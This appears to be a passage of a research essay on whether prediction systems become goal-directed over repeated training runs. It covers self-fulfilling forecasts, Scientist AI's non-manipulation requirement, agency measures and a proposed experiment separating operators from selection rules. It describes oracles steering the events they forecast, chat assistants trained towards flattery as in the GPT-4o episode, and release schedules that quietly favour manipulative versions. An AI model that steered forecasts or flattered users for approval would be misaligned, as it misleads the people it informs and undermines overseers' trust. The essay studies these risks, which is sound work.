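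The mirror symmetry alone also does not prevent steering for accuracy. Announcing 3/4 or 1/4 gives an expected squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for announcing 1/2, because the step becomes easier to predict. The last two rules in the table exploit this and still pass. Requirement 3.36 prevents this by forbidding any reward for making steps predictable. Bengio and colleagues argue that the formal definition rules out the main kinds of forbidden reward, but they leave the exact relation between the two conditions to future work. They also say that the formal condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

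### How rare a dangerous Predictor would be

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To bound the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues sort possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

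The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can currently calculate. To suggest that *R* is tiny, the paper describes a hypothetical Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Serious harm might require it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

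Bengio and colleagues call the figures illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration depends almost entirely on independence, which is unlikely to hold because the same weights produce all of a network's answers. In the experiments with simulated users, one learned link between a favourite colour and harmful advice affected many conversations. A similar flaw in the Predictor could produce thousands of wrong approvals at once.

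Outside critics have mostly discussed the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI and how people would use it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies theorems about filters to the guardrail and concludes that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. If the Scientist AI were equally powerful, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises the concern that a request for a cancer cure could produce a plan that includes building an agent. These are serious objections to relying on the whole system, but they don't show that training would select the Predictor for its effects.

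### Several forecasts that would all come true

In the random walk, any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-consistent, so some other factor must determine which one the oracle makes. Heitzig gives a more familiar example, in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed and her investors also read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower figure discourages people and a slightly higher one encourages them.

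Without any announcement, the startup's chance is 40%. If the founder then keeps asking what would happen if everyone believed the latest figure, Heitzig's formula gives 31%, 23%, 17% and 14%, and the series approaches 10%. If she starts a little above 80%, the series approaches 90%. The answers therefore settle on one of the self-consistent forecasts, depending on where she starts.

Heitzig has no objection to an oracle that influences people, since they consult it in order to act on the answer. The danger is the choice, which a capable system could learn to exploit. In Scientist AI, the Scaffold makes this choice, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. Different criteria lead to very different answers for the founder:

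- Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the least predicted harm. If failure counts as harm, it announces 90%.
- Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain one, the system announces 80%, which a small disturbance would upset.
- Heitzig would report a range, from the chance without an announcement to the figure that repeated questions lead to. Here, that is 10% to 40%, as long as announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual figures would provoke.

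The harm criterion is designed to steer towards an outcome, though in code that people can inspect. Heitzig's rule leaves no further choice once the designers have decided what counts as making no announcement. If an unannounced step of the random walk is equally likely to go either way, the rule gives exactly 1/2 at every position, which removes even the pull towards 0.

Applying any of the three criteria requires knowing how people would react to answers that the system never releases. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem, and Heitzig raises the same difficulty, since only the released answer is followed by an outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions have effects and adding the results to the training data.

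### From one training run to the next

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. The Scientist AI design prevents the effects of a Predictor's answers from feeding back into training within a run. It still allows those effects to influence later Predictors, because people may observe them and record them in a larger dataset for a later training run.

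Suppose the developers retrain on a fixed date, use the same prior and procedure, and add every new observation. In the medicine example, the records show shortages in about 40% of the winters that followed an announcement of 40%. This confirms the Predictor's earlier answer about that announcement but gives no information about an announcement of 0%. If the public starts to react more strongly, the records change, and the next Predictor's answers change only to track that reaction. If past announcements varied, the records would also show how the public responds to different figures, just as three successive watch-time models revealed the strength of their influence. Later Predictors would then have more information about how to influence people, although no training run had rewarded them for doing it.

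What the next Predictor learns depends on whether the records include the system's announcements. Suppose a Scaffold settles every tie in the random walk by announcing 3/4, so that three steps in four go right. If the records include the announcements, the next Predictor can learn that steps follow whatever the system announces. Otherwise, it learns that the marker naturally goes right 75% of the time, so the first Scaffold's arbitrary choice looks like a fact about the world. A choice of 1/4 would have persisted just as well, so the series has no goal and only preserves the first choice, like the crime records when two areas have the same crime rate.

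In discussing the Predictor's abilities, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or relying on assumptions about causes. If so, a better Predictor will need records of experiments, and somebody has to choose those experiments. Bengio and colleagues would leave such choices to people or the Scaffold. They warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

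Choosing among finished versions can also bring it back. Suppose a company releases two versions on separate copies of the random walk. One always announces 1/2, and the other, through some accident of training or of its Scaffold, pulls the marker towards 5. Both make correct forecasts, but the average squared error is 0.25 for the first and, in the long run, about 0.21 for the second. A company that keeps the more accurate version will keep the one that steers, even if both training runs satisfied Requirement 3.36. Each run then acts as the inner loop in population-based training, and the company's choice acts as the outer loop.

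A fairer comparison would give both versions the same records, including the announcements, and have each estimate the probability of a step to the right after each announcement. Both would output the announced probability and get the same score, so neither would gain from having made its own steps easier to predict.

Even the timing of retraining can introduce a preference. A permitted relabelling leaves the past unchanged, so the mirror is at the marker's position when the new Predictor comes into use. In the first run, that position was 0. If the marker is at 5 when the next run ends, the same definition then allows a pull towards 5, which it excluded before.

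Suppose that every Predictor holds the marker around the position where it found it, and the company replaces the Predictor whenever the marker is one position further right than at the last release. This takes four steps on average, so five replacements move the marker from 0 to 5 in an average of 20 steps, only twice as long as under the forbidden rule. Each Predictor is invariant relative to its own past, and only the company's replacement schedule favours moving right. If the company retrained on fixed dates instead, the marker would be equally likely to end up on either side of its starting point. Nothing in the training favours Predictors that hold the marker in place, so this calculation shows what the definition permits over a series of runs, not what is likely to happen.

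The paper's introduction briefly answers this by excluding feedback loops in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors", which would forbid both the company's comparison and its schedule. But the formal requirement and the theorem cover only a single training process. For its safety argument, the paper simply assumes that the prior and the dataset come from a neutral process, and it puts deliberate engineering of either outside its scope. *AI Safety* concludes more broadly that the design removes incentives for the Predictor to manipulate people. Over a series of runs, that conclusion also requires developers to decide when to retrain, which records to add and which version to keep without favouring the effects of earlier answers. If a company chose its next Predictor as OpenAI chose HH, partly because trial users came back more often, it would break the condition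 in the introduction even if the training code stayed the same.

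## What the cases share, and how to choose the time scale

In this table, *drift* means that answers change over many rounds without coming to fit outcomes and without anything selecting them for their effects.

| Case | Who or what closes the loop | Shortest time scale at which answers adapt | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-time predictor | Viewers, who watch promoted videos for longer | Successive retrainings | Tracking |
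| Crime forecast | Officers, who record crimes where the forecast sends them | Deployment with fixed weights | Tracking of skewed records, and drift when crime rates are equal, mostly in simulations |
| Public forecast | Everyone who reads it and reacts | Successive retrainings, or a single answer if the model searches among forecasts | In theory, tracking under refitting and steering under trial and reward |
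| Predictor in an outer selection loop | A simulated environment that changes with each answer | Usually selection among versions | Steering in two small tests, unclear for the news recommender |
| Fixed language model | A program that puts old answers and results into the next prompt | Deployment with fixed weights | Mostly drift, with tracking when feedback is detailed |
| Chat assistant | Users, who rate the answers | Successive retrainings | Steering towards approval with simulated users, which the GPT-4o episode resembles |
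| Scientist AI Predictor | People, who record the effects of its answers for a later training run | Successive retrainings | In theory, tracking, unless developers select versions by their effects |

Steering appears where a process tries different answers and keeps the ones that led to good scores. Reinforcement learning does this for the chat assistant, and copying the best learners does it in the outer loop. Training that only fits answers to a record of what happened doesn't produce steering, however strongly earlier answers influenced that record. Neither the length of the loop nor the ability of the system determines whether it steers. A learner made of two stored numbers ended up steering, while much larger language models mostly imitated their own earlier attempts. No case provides good evidence of steering within a single answer, though a model that searched through possible forecasts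 could do it.

Every loop also runs through something outside the oracle, such as viewers, officers or a company. Whether the behavior looks goal-directed therefore depends on how much of the loop one counts as the system, as well as on how long one watches.

### Including whatever made the system

Kenton and colleagues argue that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system. One of their examples is a recommender that maximises clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Earlier researchers had proposed this design to remove any reason to change people's opinions. It seems to work in a diagram of a single recommendation, because the user's changed opinions have no effect on the predicted clicks. But engineers usually fit such a user model to past clicks. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the recorded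 clicks would change, then the user model, and then the recommender's policy. A diagram shows this route only if it includes the fitting of the user model. The short time scale therefore hid a possible route, although the route doesn't prove that the recommender steers people, since one that merely tracked the logs would change too.

A wider boundary can also reveal an agent that no single part resembles. *Actor-critic* systems are a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic is in effect an oracle with one very obedient user. Kenton and colleagues describe this system at two levels of detail:

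- *Fine grain.* The diagram includes the critic's predictions, the actor's choice, the resulting state of the world, the reward, and a separate score for each part. The actor scores well by following the critic's advice, and the critic by predicting the reward correctly. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals.
- *Coarse grain.* The diagram includes only the action, the state and the reward. The algorithm finds one agent, which acts to get reward.

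Both descriptions are accurate. But an analyst who kept the fine detail and treated the actor as a mere mechanism would see the critic as the only agent. Because the critic's only goal is accuracy, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system had no goal of influencing the world.

Adding a rule for acting on predictions doesn't always turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose the video platform has one prominent position. Visitors watch video C for 5 minutes wherever it appears, and video D for 4 minutes in the prominent position but only 2 minutes elsewhere. The platform promotes the video with the highest predicted viewing time, which is C, so visitors watch 5 + 2 = 7 minutes in total. Promoting D would give 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. The predictor and the placement rule together miss this improvement, so they aren't seeking viewing time. They would reach 9 minutes if the predictor estimated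 each video's viewing time in each position and the platform chose the arrangement with the highest total. The combination would then work like an actor and a critic, because the predictions would cover the effects of the choices they guide.

### Collapsing many rounds into one

An appendix by Kenton and colleagues shows how to get from a short time scale to a long one. It uses a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and receives a reward each time. In a diagram of two rounds, the algorithm's policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one. The collapse then takes two steps:

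1. Remove the choice and the reward of round one. The payout odds used to affect the later policy through that reward, so a direct arrow from the odds to the policy takes its place.
2. Merge the odds of the two rounds into one variable, and do the same with the two policies. To observe the merged policy is to observe the one in round two, but to change it is to change both.

The collapsed diagram has the same kind of arrow that marked the mouse as an agent. It shows the algorithm adapting to the odds, whereas the two-round diagram shows it only reacting to an earlier reward. Both diagrams describe the same events, and the agent in the collapsed one summarizes the learning in the two-round one.

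A summary that leaves out earlier rounds can hide an oracle's influence on later ones. Removing a gambler's first choice is harmless because that choice doesn't change the payout odds in the next round. In the two-number test, however, a high first prediction made the next number easier to predict. If an analyst removes the first round, the next error is still low, but the diagram no longer shows that the learner's earlier answer made it low. An analyst who wants to know whether an oracle steers should therefore include at least two rounds.

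### Does agency depend on the frame?

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and their thermometer example shows that the frame can affect which variable is the decision and which is the goal. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the diagram omits the blueprint, or the goal if it omits correctness instead.

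*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this holds for agency in general. The paper starts from four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argues that each requires the observer to make a choice. The last column applies this argument to the navigation app.

| Condition for agency | What the observer must choose | Two options for the navigation app |
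|---|---|---|
| A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary lies | The forecasting function alone, or with the engineers who retrain it |
| The system is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | Live speeds only, or the monthly logs as well |
| The system has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | Accurate forecasts, or calm traffic |
| The system adapts its behaviour to the goal | Which changes count as adapting | Any new forecast, or only a new rule for making forecasts |

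Goals are the hardest of the four to pin down from behaviour. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can look like one whose goal is 20 degrees. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour. Adaptation is also hard to pin down, because it depends on which changes count. A fixed policy does different things in different situations, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself must change.

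Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and say that a frame still needs a formal definition. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the train or the ground, but two people who state which they mean will agree on the number. Similarly, two engineers can agree that the app's forecasting function stays fixed between retrainings and changes across them. The purpose of the inquiry narrows the choice further. Someone who wants to keep the river road clear needs a frame that includes whatever they can change. Kenton and colleagues similarly advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that somebody knows how to measure and set.

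Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that existing measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue this partly because goals can always be specified more finely. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and both goals often lead to the same play. They also ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese. An assistant that gets people to return raises the same problem, since its goal might be a visit tomorrow or one next year.

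Their other main reason is that agents influence each other. If two mice race for the same cheese and each watches the other, you can't make sense of either mouse's behaviour without knowing the other's strategy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An oracle and its public influence each other in a similar way.

Two precisely stated goals can still be compared, despite both arguments. For example, if an experimenter makes calm traffic harder to predict than heavy traffic, an oracle that aims for accurate forecasts would give different answers from one that aims for calm traffic. This would leave infinitely many finer goals to tell apart, but an engineer may not need to distinguish them. As for the calculation, Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that failing to measure something doesn't show it is absent.

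### Choosing the description that predicts best

Daniel Dennett's practical answer to the problem of frames is to treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The observer then works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under a broad mixture of each, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule.

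The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation made it almost certain that the triangle was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. A long, clumsy route can be stronger evidence of a goal than a short, perfect one, because it contains more steps that a goal helps to explain.

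Under their formulas, watching an oracle for longer helps only if the window contains varied situations. Suppose a system can answer only yes or no, and "yes" always serves one known goal. After a single "yes", the probability that the system is an agent is still 50%. It stays at 50% if the system says "yes" ten times in the same situation, since a simple rule explains the answers equally well. If the system says "yes" in ten different situations, the probability rises to about 99%, because a device would need a separate rule for each one.

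The method can also classify a frozen system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues' example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its full description is a long list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. By the adaptation test, the network is not an agent, since it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed so that the loser won. Likewise, "it wants approval" may predict a flattering chat assistant's answers very well, but only until users' tastes change.

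For the watch-time series, the device description is better. Orseau and colleagues note that saying a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Similarly, saying a predictor "wants" to reach 4 minutes doesn't explain why it covers half the distance each month. "Predict last month's average" explains the whole series, and it still works when viewers' habits change and the series moves toward a different value.

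Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky accident, such as the rock that happens to fit a pipe, for an agent. They also object that a choice between two actions is already so simple that no goal could shorten its description.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts with a hypothetical goal and a family of policies that pursue it with varying competence but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is the amount by which the best-fitting member of that family predicts the system's decisions better than chance:

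MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the decision) − log(1/number of options)]

For several decisions, we add up the terms before averaging. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

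That maximum grows with the number of decisions. Over ten separate choices, the 80% mouse scores 1.93, more than a perfect mouse scores in one choice. Comparing a week with a year therefore requires dividing each score by its maximum, which gives 28% for the 80% mouse and 100% for the perfect one. The score also depends on the difficulty of the goal. In another grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to three, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. The policy was still optimal, but its success was weaker evidence that it was aiming at the target.

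The paper also proves that if a system is goal-directed with respect to next week, it is at least as goal-directed with respect to tomorrow, provided that its decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's measured state. This suggests that detecting an oracle's long-term goal does not require watching it for years. The condition is demanding, though. If a chat assistant changes what its users will like next year, today's ratings may not reveal it, and one would have to measure the users' changing tastes as well.

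MEG is always zero for outcomes that a system can't influence, so a weather forecast scores zero for bringing rain. For outcomes a system can influence, the score depends heavily on which variables and options one includes. In the medicine-shortage example, if the oracle may announce only 0% or 40%, a steering oracle that always announces 0%, the forecast with the lower expected error, scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping its error low. A tracking oracle that always announces the honest 40% also scores 0.69, because MEG gives reliable failure the same score as reliable success. MEG distinguishes the two if the oracle may announce any whole percentage from 0 to 100. The steering oracle then scores 4.62, the new maximum, while the tracking oracle scores about 0.06.

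Even with the right options, MEG measures behaviour only in the circumstances that arise. A watch-time predictor that reaches the most accurate forecast by refitting gets the same score as one that selects it for its accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring behaviour under interventions, which is the strength of the adaptation test. But they criticise that test because someone must first label certain variables as mechanisms, and whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on those labels. For a repeated oracle, choosing the labels mostly means choosing the time scale.

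### Accounts that make time part of agency

Some biological accounts include time in the definition of agency. The 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde lists "spatio-temporality in action" in its title as an element of agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give a more detailed account based on *constraints*, the relatively lasting structures that channel faster processes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction on one time scale, breaks down on a slower one, and has to be replaced before the cell fails. On their account, a living system is autonomous if it keeps producing the constraints it needs, and goal-directed if it tends towards states that keep it going. It becomes an agent when its self-maintained internal organisation lets it act in anticipation of possible futures.

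By this standard, the oracles in the seven cases are not agents. An oracle's weights are a constraint, because they shape thousands of quick answers and last for weeks. But if somebody deletes them, an engineer has to restore a backup, because the oracle can't rebuild them. The company as a whole does maintain its models, but if we draw the boundary there, the agent is the company. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that current AI systems lack this kind of self-maintenance, though they don't rule out artificial agents that have it.

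The biological test doesn't measure steering. A learner in the two-number test did nothing to maintain itself, yet selection still made it give wrong answers because they brought later benefits. An oracle that fails the biological test may therefore still give unsafe answers.

López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure is easier to carry over than their definition. Investigators state the boundary and the period of time before they begin, then repeat the analysis with other plausible choices. López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a two-part test for anticipation: an internal variable must help predict the system's future success, and disrupting that variable must make the system's actions less successful. Investigators could look in a language model for a variable that represents how the public will react to a forecast. If disrupting it changed the forecast of a medicine shortage but not the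 forecast of rain, the model would be taking the reaction into account. The model might still be honest, since finding a forecast that will come true also requires predicting the reaction. The size of the announced probability would help determine whether it was honest. The measures are new, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their operational programme preliminary.

### Is every improved product an agent?

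A kettle manufacturer moves the handle after customers burn their hands. If customers had held the kettle differently, the next model would have had a different handle. So over ten years the kettle passes the adaptation test, as does almost anything people make and improve. If almost everything counts as an agent over a long enough window, we learn very little from finding one in an oracle's history.

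One reply is that the verdict is right, but the agent is the kettle together with the people who redesign it, and nobody doubts that a manufacturer has goals. Kenton and colleagues say the same of the thermostat and its designers. This avoids the absurdity but concedes most of the objection, because we then learn almost nothing about the kettle from the verdict.

A better reply is that the longer window is informative for an oracle if part of the adaptation in it happens without anyone's judgement. The kettle stops improving when its designers leave, but a script that retrains a model every month, compares versions and releases the best one can carry on without its designers. The script may also find ways to raise its score that no designer thought of, as population-based training did.

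### Does the goal belong to the operators?

The opposite objection is that any goal in these loops belongs to the people who run them. OpenAI's staff wanted people to come back to ChatGPT and chose a version that brought them back. On this view, the model was only a means to their goal, just as a thermostat is a means to the temperature someone has set.

Existing methods can't separate the operators from the loop when the loop produces what the operators want. Kenton and colleagues tried their algorithm on a game in which a robot and the human it helps have the same goal. It assigned all the decisions to a single agent, which they regard as an error and hope to fix. The algorithm could likewise merge a company that wants more visits with a selection process that produces them.

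Krueger and colleagues wanted learners that ignored the future, but the outer loop still selected answers for their later effects. The objection therefore fails as a general claim, though it may be right about a particular company.

### Replacing the operators with a fixed rule

An experiment could test the objection for a particular loop by cutting the link from the operators' judgement to the oracle and checking what still adapts. The public would go on reacting as before. Kenton and colleagues imagined similar experiments for the mouse.

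Take the share-price oracle, whose best forecast is 100 as long as traders ignore it. The experimenter sets up many separate copies of the market and runs the oracle in four ways:

- *Operators.* People decide when to retrain and which version to release, as usual.
- *Scoring rule.* A program retrains on the first of each month, makes ten versions and keeps whichever had the lowest error in a market of its own.
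- *Random rule.* The program does the same but picks one of the ten at random.
- *Frozen model.* Nobody retrains or replaces the model, which still sees recent prices and news.

The experimenter then makes traders ready to adopt 120 if the oracle announces it. As before, only a steering oracle then has a reason to move.

| Where forecasts move to 120 | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Only with the operators | The operators steer, and the oracle is their tool |
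| With the operators and the scoring rule | Selection by score is enough to steer, whatever the operators intend |
| With the scoring rule but not the operators | Selection would steer, and the operators are holding it back |
| With the random rule as well, but not the frozen model | Training itself steers |
| With the frozen model as well | The model steers during a deployment or within a single answer |
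| Nowhere | No sign of steering, as long as the oracle had a way to discover the change |

The experiment needs many copies of the market because, by chance, the result from a single market could easily be misleading. Suppose that each month there is a 5% probability that exactly one of the ten versions announces 120 by accident. The scoring rule will keep that version, and later retraining will leave it at 120 because the price now follows it. After 24 months, about 71% of the markets under the scoring rule will have moved to 120. The random rule picks the unusual version only one time in ten, so about 11% of its markets will have moved. With 20 markets for each rule, that is roughly 14 markets under the scoring rule and 2 under the random rule. At one retraining a month, the experiment takes two years, but a company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, could complete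 24 rounds in five days.

To be a fair substitute, the program should also produce forecasts that look like the operators' before the change. Otherwise, a later difference might only reflect a different retraining schedule. The experiment shows who or what has to remain in the loop for the goal to be pursued, but it can't show where the goal originally came from, since somebody wrote the scoring rule.

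The GPT-4o episode suggests that operators' decisions can either increase flattery or reduce it. A rule based only on return visits would probably also have led to the flattering version's release, but it would have provided no reason to withdraw it.
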